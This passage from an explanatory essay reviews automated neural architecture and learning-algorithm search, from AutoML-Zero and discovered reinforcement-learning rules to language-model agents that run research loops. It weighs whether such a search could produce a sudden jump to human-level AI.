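Some searches aim for a better model at a given size. *STAR* (2024), from the company Liquid AI, evolves combinations of known components to improve quality while reducing the number of weights or the memory the model needs as it generates text. The search in *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) produced a small model that was at least 1.21 percentage points more accurate on reasoning tasks than comparison models with about 500 million weights.

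These are useful products, but they are weak evidence for the billion-dollar search scenario. A model that learns by imitating another is unlikely to become much more capable than the one it imitates, and Shah would expect small gains at a fixed size. However, companies publish little about their strongest models, so they may have used search in ways that outsiders can't see.

### Scored small, used large

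Nearly all these searches scored candidates with small models or short training and then used the winners at a larger size, which can mislead. The search that produced Primer made the feed-forward part 12 times as wide as the rest of the network, instead of the usual four. Because this helped dramatically with 35 million weights but much less in larger models, So and colleagues left it out of the final design.

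A design can also fail without any change in size. Narang and colleagues tested dozens of published changes to the transformer in models of about 223 million weights, and most made no meaningful difference. Most of the exceptions were small changes, added weights or computation, or were first developed in the same code. Errors in copying the designs seem an unlikely explanation, because the team asked the inventors of 12 changes to check its versions, and all six who replied confirmed that the versions were correct. Poor settings may explain some failures, but one design still couldn't match the standard transformer after the team tried 25 settings.

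Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and larger models. They trained every version with the same data and settings and measured average accuracy on 12 language tasks. At 1.2 billion weights, only two changes gave improvements that were still statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They then tested 12 of the changes at 3 billion weights.

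| Change to the transformer | Gain at 1.2 billion weights, in points | Gain at 3 billion weights, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick (sets small attention shares to zero) | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm (rescales numbers at different places) | +0.67 | training failed |
| QK-Norm (rescales queries and keys) | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Squared ReLU, from Primer | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| QK-Norm with a different gate | +0.34 | +1.69 |
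| Sigmoid attention (shares need not add up to one) | −16.12 | −18.03 |

At the smaller size, the standard model's score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. HybridNorm was one of the two clear winners there, but at the larger size its training failed with all three seeds, and two other changes also failed. The remaining nine had effects in the same direction at both sizes, seven positive and two negative, but the order of the seven good ones changed. The correlation between their two rankings was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few changes. Zhao and colleagues also compared all seven with a single run of the standard model at the larger size, so an unlucky run would have made all seven look better.

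Small tests therefore seem good at identifying bad changes but poor at finding the best of the good ones. The choice of score also matters. Sigmoid attention's validation loss was only 2.4% above the standard model's, even though its accuracy dropped 16 points. A search that used only loss as its score could easily have kept it. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, recommends especially careful tests at several sizes before anyone relies on a searched rule such as Lion.

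These results also bear on the possibility, raised earlier, that only a search with enough compute to train large candidates would find the right design. No change in these tests went from useless at one size to far ahead at the next. The changes that helped at 3 billion weights produced gains of less than two points, and each had already shown a smaller or similar gain at 1.2 billion. Zhao and colleagues allow, however, that some of the changes that failed may help in much larger models.

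### How general language models arrived

As far as is publicly known, the most general AI systems came from scaling up transformers that people had designed and improved in many ways. An early and well-documented example is GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay responding to GPT-3, points out that the model's architecture was already two years old and far from the best transformer then available. The essay argues that intelligence comes mostly from training simple networks at a very large scale, and that researchers had put too much faith in complicated designs.

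If that is right, a search over architectures would miss most of the gain. But GPT-3 shows only that a simple design was enough for a large advance, not that a better one would have added little. If Primer's savings held at GPT-3's size, they would have been worth having.

GPT-3 is also relevant to Ofer's suggestion that a single large training run might produce a jump. Its loss followed the same power law as smaller models, so its improvement in predicting text was expected, but its ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt surprised many people, including the essay's author. This flexibility was hard to predict from standard language benchmarks.

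Both observations can be true because, as Shah suspected, success at whole tasks can rise sharply while the underlying abilities improve smoothly. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the task 8% of the time, and at 99% per step, it does so 61% of the time.

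GPT-3 therefore supports both Ofer's claim that a large run can surprise people and Shah's expectation that a slightly weaker system will exist beforehand. OpenAI had trained smaller models of the same design, and their losses helped to predict the large model's. A run with a new architecture might have no such predecessors. The transformer's record of smooth improvement is much weaker evidence about such a run, unless the developers first train smaller versions of the new design.

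## Searches that start with few human-made parts

Primer and Lion came from the freest searches described so far, and both searches began with a program that people had written. A search that found human-level AI without human involvement would have to do much more by itself. In an ordinary search, such as a run of aging evolution in the NASNet space, people still decide:

- the operations on offer, such as ready-made convolutions and pooling;
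- the outer structure, including how many cells to stack and where to shrink the image;
- the data;
- the training method;
- the score that ranks the candidates;
- the budget, and when to stop.

The 2017 search that grew networks from trivial starting points determined much of their outer structure, but people still supplied the rest of this list.

### Programs built from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed the ready-made layers, the outer structure and the training method all at once. Each candidate in the search is a short computer program that works on a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. The programs can use 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sines, matrix multiplication and drawing a random number. Derivatives are not included, so a program that trains by gradient descent has to build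 the gradient calculation from the other operations.

Every program has three functions:

- *Setup* runs once and fills the memory, for instance with starting weights.
- *Predict* reads one example and writes a number, which counts as the program's answer.
- *Learn* runs next, reads the correct answer, and can change anything in the memory.

The search scored a program by running Setup, alternating Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then running Predict alone on the validation examples. A typical task was to distinguish two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using images that a random projection had reduced from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The program's score was its median accuracy over up to ten such tasks.

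The search used aging evolution, with samples of ten programs, and started from a population of empty programs. Each change inserted or deleted a line, rewrote one whole function at random, or altered one detail of a line, such as a constant or the memory address it read. Many changes had no effect, so the search compared each program's first 20 predictions with those of earlier programs and reused the old score if they matched.

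One processor core got through 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. At those speeds, the largest runs, which used 10,000 cores for about five days, covered between $9 \times 10^{12}$ and $4 \times 10^{13}$ programs, compared with 20,000 candidates for a run in the NASNet space. That is still a tiny fraction of the possible programs. Predict and Learn could have up to 66 lines in total, with 58 operations to choose from on each line, so the choice of operations alone allows $58^{66} \approx 10^{116}$ programs.

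Acceptable programs were rare even in simple tests. In one set, the answer was a weighted sum of eight inputs, and the team made the search easier by fixing the number of lines and offering only the operations that a known solution needs. Random search found one acceptable program in every $10^7$, and evolution was about five times as efficient. On harder versions, acceptable programs were as rare as one in $10^{12}$. In a blog post also called *AutoML-Zero*, Real and Liang (2020) report that evolution could be tens of thousands of times faster than random search. Defenders of guided search had predicted a large advantage like this for wide spaces.

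### What the search rediscovered

The team next generated data with small neural networks that had random weights, and tested whether evolution could reproduce those networks. When the team scored programs on a single network, the winning program copied that network's weights into its own code as constants. When the team used as many as 100 different networks, copying no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients layer by layer. People had again fixed the number of lines and offered only the operations that such a program needs, so they had already supplied much of the answer.

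The main experiments used the full list of operations and real images. According to Real and Liang, the first useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. Programs that learned their weights by gradient descent came next, in a flawed form that evolution soon corrected, and a series of refinements followed. The best program that emerged computes

$$o = (x+u)^{\top}\, W\, (x-u), \qquad g = \delta\,(x+u)(x-u)^{\top}$$

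where $x$ is the image, $u$ a vector of random noise, $W$ the weights and $o$ the output, which a fixed formula turns into a probability. The error $\delta$ is the correct answer minus that probability, and $g$ is the gradient, which the program scales to length one before using it. Because $x$ appears twice, the program can respond to combinations of features that a linear model would miss.

The program uses the sum of all the weight matrices it has had during training for its final answers, which resembles weight averaging, a known human technique. Predict ends by putting the summed weights in place. During training, Learn always runs next and puts the working weights back, but Learn never runs during validation, so the summed weights stay.

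Real and colleagues then tuned the program's constants for full-size images and gave two hand-designed models the same total computation. All the tasks in the table involve two classes at a time.

| Images | Linear model | Two-layer network | Best evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| Street numbers (SVHN) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
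| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

On CIFAR-10, the evolved program made about 10% fewer mistakes than the two-layer network, which was much less accurate than the convolutional networks of the time. In 13 of 20 runs, the winning program beat the two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. With so few runs, the true success rate could be from about 41% to 85%.

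Three further experiments, with 30 runs each, started from a working two-layer network and changed the task. With only 80 training examples, 8 of the 30 runs found a way of adding noise that helps prevent memorising, but none did with 800 examples. When training was short, all 30 runs produced a step size that shrank over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer. With ten classes, 24 runs set the step size from the average of the weights. No run did this with two classes, and the team could not explain why it appeared with ten.

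The first of these results is relevant to Ofer's lucky run. If 8 runs in 30 make a discovery, the chance that five runs all miss it is $(22/30)^5 \approx 21\%$. Runs in a sparse space can therefore differ in what they invent much more than the image searches did. But this invention was modest, and a dozen runs would very probably have found it.

The search stopped well short of modern methods, partly because of choices people had made. Programs handled one example at a time, which ruled out techniques that compare examples within a batch. They had no loops, so evolution had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. Some programs also depended on coincidences in the small tasks. One computed its step size from the length of a vector, which happened to be a good value on the small tasks but not on larger images. People had to find such lines and replace them by hand. Real and Liang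 acknowledge that they had not yet evolved a fundamentally new algorithm.

### Learning rules found by machine

Other researchers kept the neural network and gradient descent but used a search to find the rule that determines what a network learns. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in a game or other environment and learns from the rewards it receives. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) searched for an entire rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. Although they discovered the rule in toy environments, it achieved what they call non-trivial performance on Atari video games.

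A larger version appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a rule that takes the form of a second neural network, the meta-network. The agent produces its choices of action and some extra predictions whose meaning nobody has specified. The meta-network looks at these and at the rewards, and defines the loss that the agent should reduce. In simplified form, there are again two loops:

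$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta} L_{\eta}(\theta), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\,\nabla_{\eta} J\big(\theta(\eta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is an agent's weights, $\eta$ the meta-network's weights, $L_\eta$ the loss the meta-network defines, and $J$ the agents' performance after some learning; $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents follow a random rule. Hundreds of agents use the same rule to learn in parallel, each in its own environment. The outer loop calculates how a small change to the rule would have altered their performance, and adjusts the rule to improve it.

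Disco57 came from a search that used 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored 13.86 on them, better than earlier human-designed rules. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, and by the usual convention for these games, 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Performance elsewhere is a better test, because the search had used the same games. Disco57 also did well on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and on Crafter and NetHack, which involve exploration and survival. A second version, Disco103, came from a search on a wider set of environments and performed even better.

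People still chose the environments, designed the networks, decided what information the meta-network would receive, and supplied gradient descent for both loops. But they left a central part of the learning algorithm to the search, and the result beat rules that experts had refined for years. Some of the extra predictions turned out to forecast large rewards and how uncertain the agent's upcoming choices would be.

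The progress looks more gradual than sudden. A weaker rule from the same line of work existed five years earlier, and Oh and colleagues report that performance rose with the number and variety of environments and with the amount of experience. Shah would have expected both. It is less clear how much of the progress depended on Oh and colleagues' particular method. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of earlier comparisons between ways of finding such rules.

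### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would search over training environments as well as architectures and learning algorithms, all together, until general AI emerged. Clune considers the environments the hardest part and the least studied.

POET, a program that Clune helped to develop, creates its own tasks as it searches. It starts with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. Once the robot performs well enough, POET copies the course and changes it slightly, for example by widening a gap. It discards the new course if it is too easy or if it is too hard for every current robot. Otherwise, it copies the robot that does best on the new course and trains the copy there. POET also sometimes replaces a robot that has stopped improving with one from another course, so the population can escape local optima. However, POET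 could vary only a few features of the ground, so its robots could not learn unrelated skills such as mathematics.

Clune gives two main reasons to think this approach can work. First, Darwinian evolution, a simple process with no understanding, produced the human mind, so at least one such search has succeeded. Second, in machine learning, learned solutions have repeatedly overtaken hand-written ones. Programmers spent decades writing detectors for edges and textures, but after 2012, networks that learned their own detectors did better. He expects learned architectures and learning algorithms to overtake hand-designed ones too. The alternative, as he sees it, is for people to discover dozens or hundreds of components and then work out how to combine them.

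Clune acknowledged that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation, and that nobody knows how much of it a cleverer search could avoid. He also acknowledged that people would still supply some parts, such as the kinds of artificial neuron. He thought his approach was somewhat more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain. He expected hand-built systems to be more capable in the near to middle term.

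That last expectation has been correct so far. One of his supporting examples is weaker now. In 2019 he pointed out that searched architectures held the records for image classification, but people designed the architecture behind today's general language models. Those models also needed far fewer separately engineered components than one would expect from his description of the manual approach, a possibility he had allowed for.

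Clune also discusses a scenario close to Ofer's, in which somebody combines the right ingredients and an amount of computation that had previously achieved little is suddenly enough. The researchers might not realize what they had until afterwards. The jump would come from a new kind of search rather than a larger budget, so increasingly expensive searches of the old kind would give no warning. Clune thought this was possible but unlikely to happen soon, and he expected many signs of progress first.

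### Byrnes's case for human-written algorithms

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who later wrote *Foom & Doom 1*, argued against this route in a 2021 online essay. He expects human-level AI to be a learning algorithm that can read a book and afterwards understand the subject better. He thinks people will write that algorithm, as they wrote gradient descent and designed the transformer, while outer-loop searches tune its settings or fill in small missing pieces. In his analogy, the human programmer corresponds to evolution, the code to the genome, and training to a lifetime of learning.

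Byrnes argues that automated design suits things that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier fits this description because it runs thousands of times a second and has to capture many details of how trucks and frogs look. A learning algorithm can take weeks to run and rests on a few general principles that people can understand, so by this argument it is a poor fit for automated design.

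The length of each trial also limits how much a search can contribute. To test a human-level learning algorithm, one has to let it build up an understanding of the world, which Byrnes guesses would take at least weeks or months. Suppose each trial takes a month, and a laboratory runs 1,000 at once and bases the next round on the winner. Picking one winner out of 1,000 conveys at most $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$ bits of information, so ten years of this would contribute at most

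$$120 \times \log_2 1{,}000 \approx 1{,}200 \text{ bits},$$

or about two lines of text. *AutoML-Zero* gained at most 3.3 bits each time it picked the best of ten programs, but a trial took less than a millisecond, so it could afford trillions of them.

Byrnes added that an algorithm found inside a large network would probably run slowly. To sort a list, for example, it would have to use matrix multiplications, even though the computer has much faster methods. He expected a slowdown of several factors of ten. One commenter thought the slowdown would be well under tenfold if people chose an architecture that suited the hardware.

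Another commenter objected that Byrnes had overlooked *AutoML-Zero* and a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues. The 2021 search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent corrects each prediction using a slightly later one. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied only a formula for the loss, at most 104 bits by his calculation, and that humans had written the code around it, probably thousands of lines. The researchers had also made sure the search space included known methods.

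The 2025 rule found by Oh and colleagues is harder to answer in this way. Byrnes had written that he knew of no learning algorithm with state-of-the-art results that a search had designed from scratch. This rule was not designed entirely from scratch, but it is a whole neural network rather than a short formula, and the researchers had to study it to learn what its predictions meant. Their outer loop also avoids the limit calculated above, because it uses a gradient to work out how to change every weight in the rule, whereas picking a winner only identifies the best candidate. Byrnes's best remaining reply is that although a fairly short game can show whether a rule is helping an agent, a rule for learning over months or years might need trials of that length.

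A commenter suggested getting around this by letting new candidates inherit what earlier ones have learned, as the networks in the 2017 search inherited weights. Byrnes thought this would work only if people had first designed the structure that holds the knowledge, which would already settle much of how the AI works. The commenter saw no reason why evolution couldn't decide what to copy.

Shah, another participant in the discussion, objected that ordinary training had produced a learning algorithm of a sort as a by-product, since nobody wrote the procedure that GPT-3 uses to learn a new task from its prompt. Byrnes answered that this kind of learning was too limited, because he doubted that a model could keep building new ideas on earlier ones without changing its weights. Shah thought an external memory that the model could read and write might take the place of weight changes.

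Byrnes expects outer-loop searches to play a part in reaching human-level AI. As far as he knows, it might be only a few more such searches away, though he doubts it. If people had already written almost the whole learning algorithm, a search might need to supply only one more piece, perhaps no bigger than the 104-bit formula. Ofer's scenario could then come true in a weaker form, with a search finding the last piece after people had done most of the design. Capabilities would jump only if the same algorithm achieved little with any slightly worse piece, and Shah would expect the search to have tried several that worked almost as well.

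## Searches in which language models propose the designs

In a newer kind of search, a language model proposes new designs. It reads the code of earlier designs and their scores, then writes new code, and another program trains and scores the resulting network. In most of the searches so far, the rules for proposing designs contained no knowledge of why a design might work. Aging evolution, for example, changes one detail at random and relies on selection to remove the failures.

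Using a language model to propose designs changes both the search strategy and the search space. The model was trained on much of the published research on neural networks, so it can propose changes similar to ones that worked elsewhere. People also no longer have to list the permitted operations in advance, because the search can reach any design the model can write as a working program.

### One loop, step by step

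A simple example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small public project in which an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) experiments overnight with the training code of a small language model. The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the network, the optimizer and the training loop, all of which the agent may change. The third contains plain-text instructions, which a person writes and revises.

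The loop then goes as follows.

1. The agent reads the instructions, the current training code and the results so far.
2. It edits the training file, for instance by adding layers or changing the step size.
3. The program trains a new model for exactly five minutes on one GPU.
4. The program scores the model on validation text.
5. If the score is better than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
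6. The agent goes back to step 1.

The score is the number of bits per byte,

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token of the text, $N$ the number of tokens and $B$ the number of bytes. Lower is better. Perplexity per token would depend on how the model splits text into tokens, but bits per byte does not, so it allows a fair comparison between models with different vocabularies.

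Each experiment takes five minutes, so the agent runs about 12 an hour, or about 100 in a night. One overnight run in March 2026 lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.970. The fixed time limit lets the agent compare large and small networks directly, but it also favors whatever learns fastest on that particular chip. Karpathy notes that results from different machines are therefore not comparable.

The rule in step 5 also lets some useless edits through. Suppose that 100 edits in a row make no real difference and that scores vary only by luck. The first edit has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. On average, the loop would keep

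$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{101} \approx 4.2$$

of these edits. Retraining the kept versions with new seeds would expose most of them, at the price of fewer experiments per night.

Fortune (2026) reports that some critics thought Karpathy had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML, the automated machine learning that large laboratories had used for years. The criticism is fair about the loop. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* divides the loop into a search space, a source of proposals, a score and a keep-or-revert rule, and a search from 2018 would have the same parts. Only the source of proposals, a language model, is new, and its value depends on how much informed proposals improve on random ones.

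### A hundred experiments by one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, ran a similar loop for about ten weeks, with roughly 100 experiments and 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent had to improve an image network in which attention compares channels (the outputs of different filters) instead of positions in the picture. Most published recipes are for attention between positions, so the agent could not simply copy one.

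Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first experiment added a feed-forward part to every attention block, which accounted for 21.41 of the 26.92 percentage points gained. The original 2017 transformer already had that part, so most of the gain came from repairing an incomplete starting design. Progress slowed sharply after the first few experiments. The network also grew from 1.7 to 5.8 million weights over the whole series.

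| Stage on CIFAR-10 | Experiments | Accepted | Average gain per accepted change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic architecture | 6 | 4 | 5.71 |
| Training settings and overall layout | 7 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Further variations of the settings | 29 | 6 | 0.17 |

Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to published papers and explicitly allowed it to change the code as well as the settings. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.10% to 96.59%. They conclude that the workflow mattered at least as much as the agent's ability. That is plausible, but they changed several things at once and made only one run. They predict that other runs would show the same early gains, long plateau and partial recovery, and invite others to test this.

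The workflow also helps explain the plateau. The agent could test only one change at a time and had to discard any change that didn't bring an immediate improvement. It couldn't reach a better design two changes away if each change did harm on its own. An evolutionary search with a tiny population has the same limitation. A language model can easily write both changes in one edit, but the rules people had set prevented this.

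After a bold experiment failed, the agent made only small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. In the final stage, on ImageNet, the agent repeatedly recommended in its notes a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then varied the same design again in its next experiment. Only two of the 18 ImageNet experiments improved accuracy, by a total of 0.26 points.

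Some findings reversed between stages. Blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100, where the network was nearly four times as large. The dataset and the network changed together, so it is unclear which caused the reversal. The agent rechecked such settings only after a person told it to.

### When the proposals level off

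In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether a language model can replace ordinary architecture search or works better alongside it. Their system, AgentNAS, separates the language model from the ordinary search.

1. The language model proposes up to eight designs at a time, each with its own training settings, and sees their scores before it proposes more. After at most 160 designs, the program trains the best eight fully and keeps one, the seed.
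2. The language model divides the seed into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each.
3. Aging evolution looks for the best combination of alternatives, with a budget of 160 more designs.

Twenty slots with eight options each allow $8^{20} \approx 10^{18}$ combinations. In an early experiment, having a slot for each individual operation allowed up to $10^{90}$ combinations, which Jeong and colleagues considered far too many to search.

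Jeong and colleagues tried AgentNAS on 17 tasks, including heart recordings, satellite data and chess positions, and it beat the published results on 11. The seed from step 1 beat them on 10 by itself. The language model's proposals improved quickly but soon levelled off. For several combinations of task and language model, spending the rest of the budget on evolution then gave better results than further proposals. The researchers think this is because each proposal is close to an independent sample, whereas evolution systematically recombines parts that have already done well.

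The researchers repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds on six of the tasks, which few studies of this kind have done. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the test error.

| Task | Language model alone | With evolution afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Images projected onto a sphere | 47.42 ± 4.01% | 45.21 ± 3.93% |
| Tiled images (CIFARTile) | 10.34 ± 2.93% | 9.09 ± 3.35% |
| Outcomes of chess games | 36.59 ± 3.14% | 34.59 ± 2.82% |
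| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 8.10 ± 1.63% | 8.21 ± 1.46% |
| Language task | 1.64 ± 1.31% | 2.10 ± 1.50% |
| Fluid flow (relative error × 1,000) | 5.73 ± 1.27 | 6.57 ± 1.99 |

Evolution helped on the first three tasks and slightly raised the average error on the others. Each of the three gains is statistically significant on its own, but only the chess result ($p = 0.005$) would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests. The main results, which come from one seed, look more impressive. On the sphere task, evolution cut the error by 6.4 points in that run, compared with an average of 2.2 points over ten seeds.

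Results varied much more between these runs than between the evolutionary searches of 2017, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, though these tasks are different and mostly harder. Ofer's lucky run depends on both a wide spread and a heavy upper tail, and these results show no sign of a heavy tail. The lucky sphere result, an error of 38.71%, is 1.65 standard deviations better than the average, close to the roughly 1.54 expected for the best of ten draws from a normal distribution.

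The search algorithm in step 3 made little difference, as random search and evolution each won on three of the six tasks. The space mattered far more. On the tiled images, 160 random draws from the language model's space led to an error of 11.28%, while a random search of 1,000 designs in einspace, a much wider space of basic operations, ended at 69.10%. The older searches owed most of their success to the spaces people chose, but here the language model did much of the work of designing the space. However, two of the weaker models that Jeong and colleagues tried sometimes produced spaces with defective parts.

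### Choosing which design to develop

A search led by a language model also has to decide which earlier design to show the model next. Karpathy's loop always continues from the best design so far. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps every design in a family tree, which starts empty, with no human-made network to copy. One language model suggests an idea, a second writes the code, and the new design becomes a child of the one it modifies.

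Before each step, the program gives every branch a value. If a branch contains $n$ designs with scores $x_{[1]} \ge x_{[2]} \ge \dots \ge x_{[n]}$, its value is the average of the top fraction $\tau$ of them:

$$V = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_{[i]}, \qquad k = \max\big(1, \lceil \tau n \rceil\big).$$

Suppose one branch has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 and another has four scores of 0.6. The second branch has the higher average over all its scores (0.60 against 0.55), although the first produced the only strong designs. With $\tau$ at one half, the first branch has a value of 0.9 and the second 0.6. The program starts from the root every time and follows the branch with the highest value until it finds a design with room for another child. If a branch stops producing good designs as it grows, its value falls and the search can return to a branch it had left.

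Yu, Jiu and colleagues prove that if a branch's value were the best score in it, the search would be equivalent to a greedy search, which makes several variants, continues from the best and never returns to the others. They compared the rules on CIFAR-10, running three complete 100-step searches with each rule.

| Rule | Accuracy in the three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| New designs from scratch each time | 96.94%, 96.59%, 96.60% | 96.71% |
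| Greedy | 96.34%, 96.92%, 97.06% | 96.77% |
| Branch value from all scores | 96.81%, 95.66%, 96.49% | 96.32% |
| Branch value from the top scores | 97.39%, 97.26%, 97.11% | 97.25% |

All three runs that used the last rule beat all nine other runs. If the rules were equally good, the chance of this result would be 1 in 220. Each figure is the best test accuracy among three finalists, so all are slightly too high.

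The first row is the most informative about language models. The model wrote networks that reached 96.71% without feedback from earlier results, and a well-organized search cut the remaining errors by only about 16%. Feedback alone did not reliably help, since the greedy rule did barely better than starting afresh and averaging all scores did worse. Results varied little among the good runs, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points.

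In longer searches of up to 300 steps, again with three runs, the best design reached an error of 2.05 ± 0.06%. The ± figure again measures retraining noise, because it comes from training that one design four times. The search that found this design took 0.63 GPU-days, compared with 2,000 for NASNet. The design has about seven million weights, more than twice as many as the DARTS network it beat, but a smaller design from a different run also beat DARTS, with an error of 2.38% and 2.25 million weights.

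### The pull of familiar designs

A language model that has learned from published research may keep proposing designs that researchers have already published. Jeong and colleagues saw this on some tasks but not others when they compared three language models in AgentNAS. For the fluid-flow task, all three models proposed a Fourier neural operator, a well-known human design for fluid-flow equations. For the chess task, one proposed a network with a separate branch for each type of piece, another proposed a transformer, and the third proposed a convolutional network.

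Safdar and Saadeldin observed that their agent mostly selected and adapted ideas from the literature, but could reject a familiar idea when the evidence was clear. For example, transformers usually do better with several attention calculations in parallel, but the agent tried this twice, got worse results both times, and kept a single calculation.

Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, tried to counter the bias by leaving fewer decisions to the language model. Their method, LLMasTool, extracts reusable parts from public code libraries and represents each network as a tree of these parts. An ordinary program chooses the type of edit, such as inserting or replacing a part, and often its location. The program also chooses how far to follow the language model's preferences. Some prompts rely on them, some push against them, and some leave the language model only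 the final details. The program records which types of edit and prompt have raised the score and favors those, but occasionally tries the others.

To see which parts of the method helped, the researchers let each version of the method try 100 designs, starting from a small network made by people. They trained each design for one epoch on photographs in 100 categories.

| Version of the search | Best accuracy |
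|---|---|
| Starting network | 24.21% |
| Language model rewrites the code | 28.62% |
| Language model chooses an edit to the tree | 33.45% |
| Program chooses the direction, with or against the model's preferences | 34.00% |
| As above, with some prompts that leave the model little to decide | 36.18% |
| As above, with repetition of successful types of edit | 38.86% |
| Full method, which also learns what tends to succeed | 40.78% |

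Accuracy rose as the program took over more of the decisions. The language model was small, with 8 billion weights, and a stronger one might gain less from this guidance. One epoch of training is also only a rough test of a design. Accuracy dropped to 33.22% in another version with a different rule for learning from past edits, so the outcome depends a good deal on details like this.

When Yoshimura and colleagues restricted the full method to basic components and the parts of the starting network, accuracy fell from 40.78% to 33.21%. Much of the method's success therefore depended on access to parts that other researchers had written. It moves beyond the designs the language model usually proposes partly by drawing on a larger collection of human designs.

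They also ran three complete searches under the training rules and size limits of NAS-Bench-201. After 100 designs, accuracy averaged 95.08% on CIFAR-10 and 76.52% on CIFAR-100, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.28 points. The best designs in the original space reach 94.37% and 73.51%. Searching a wider space thus brought gains that were impossible in the original space, but the three runs still reached similar accuracies.

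### Agents and people on the same problem

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a 124-million-weight language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. It provides the best public evidence of agents' work on a problem that people have also studied closely. METR (2026), a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified all 77 records set from May 2024 to March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, or an average of 4.6% per record.

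Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent improved how several GPUs share the work and adjusted some of the network's skip connections. Two others sped up low-level calculations. The fourth changed the training schedule and found that one of the program's settings had no effect, an error that people had missed for months. METR rates all four ideas as shallow to moderate, with none comparable to Muon, an optimizer that came from the speedrun and was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

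That doesn't show that agents have worse ideas than people, since METR points out that many recent human records are similar and that four cases are too few to detect a difference. Nobody has published how many failed attempts came before the four successes or how much compute they used. The agents' language models may also have learned relevant ideas from public code, including earlier versions of the speedrun.

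Shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up in this contest. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and new inventions 1.6. A system that only finds and adapts known techniques could therefore be very useful. METR also mentions that AlphaEvolve, a search in which language models rewrite programs, made some low-level GPU programs faster. Such gains let a laboratory train the same network with less computing time, but they don't produce a more capable design.

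The speedrun is also a long search, by people and agents together, and it advanced through many small steps. One of the larger steps, a 30% speed-up, came from switching to a newly released software library. Shah would have expected this kind of gradual progress. But the speedrun concerns only how fast one small model trains, so its history cannot rule out a jump in what a much larger model can do.

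### Whether people are still involved

Karpathy's loop can run overnight without anyone intervening, so in the narrowest sense it needs no human involvement. Longer runs have involved people more. Safdar and Saadeldin list every intervention they made over ten weeks. Besides writing the original instructions, they gave the agent access to papers, changed the datasets, told it to attempt bolder ideas and decided when to stop. They also once gave it five example directions, and its later experiments included versions of all five. People still made the choices behind any search, such as the data and the score.

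In a blind evolutionary search, human knowledge enters only through the search space, the starting point and the score. When a language model proposes the designs, every proposal also draws on decades of published research. The success of such a search is therefore poor evidence about what a search could find without that research, even if nobody makes a decision along the way.

This dependence on a language model is a problem for the billion-dollar search scenario. If the search needs a model that can do AI research nearly as well as people, the first human-level system would have an obvious predecessor, already close to human level in at least that field. If a much weaker model is enough, as it was for the small image networks above, human-level AI could still arrive by surprise. But people could also use that model in thousands of cheaper searches, and Shah would ask why none of them had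 found anything close.

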